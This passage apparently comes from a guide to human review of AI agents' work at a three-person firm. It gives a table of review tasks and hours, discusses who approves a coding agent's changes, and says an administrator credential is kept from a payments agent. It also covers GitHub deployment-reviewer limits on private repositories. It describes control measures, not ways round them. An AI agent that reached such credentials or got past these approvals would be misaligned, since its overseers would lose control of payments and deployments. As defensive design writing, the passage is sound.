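| Comparison of old and new charges | Cara | 1 hour | One night |
| Later review of five other changes | Ben | 1 hour | None |
| Release of ten payments | Ana | 30 minutes | A few hours |
| Call about new bank details | Ben | 15 minutes | Three working days |
| Reconciliation with bank data | Ben | 30 minutes | None |
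| Later review of three small payments | Ben | 15 minutes | None |

The total is 6.5 hours, or about 5% of three 40-hour weeks. Giving all 50 pull requests the same 45-minute review would alone take Ben 37.5 hours, nearly a full week. Tiers therefore make human review feasible for this firm, but they leave most code changes without a person's approval.

Ben does five of the 6.5 hours, which is a problem when Ben is ill or away. Ana and Cara could let revenue changes wait, or pay an outside engineer to review them. An outside accountant could handle the bank checks. Letting Ana approve the coding agent's work during Ben's holiday would be a mistake, because Ana would then be both proposer and approver.

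Someone also has to hold the administrator's account. Cara, who doesn't direct the coding agent, is a reasonable choice, but the credential should stay on a separate device that the payments agent can't reach. The firm may also have to pay for a more expensive GitHub plan. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* says that on the Free, Pro and Team plans, required deployment reviewers and waiting periods work only for public repositories. A firm with private code could avoid the upgrade by keeping the production credential away from the agents and having Ben start each deployment of revenue code by hand.

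A larger company can spread this work among more people and keep substitutes available, but it has more repositories, bank accounts and exceptions to maintain. Its approvers may also know less about each change. At the three-person firm, Ben probably knows what the fee should be and might recognise the printer's voice on the phone.
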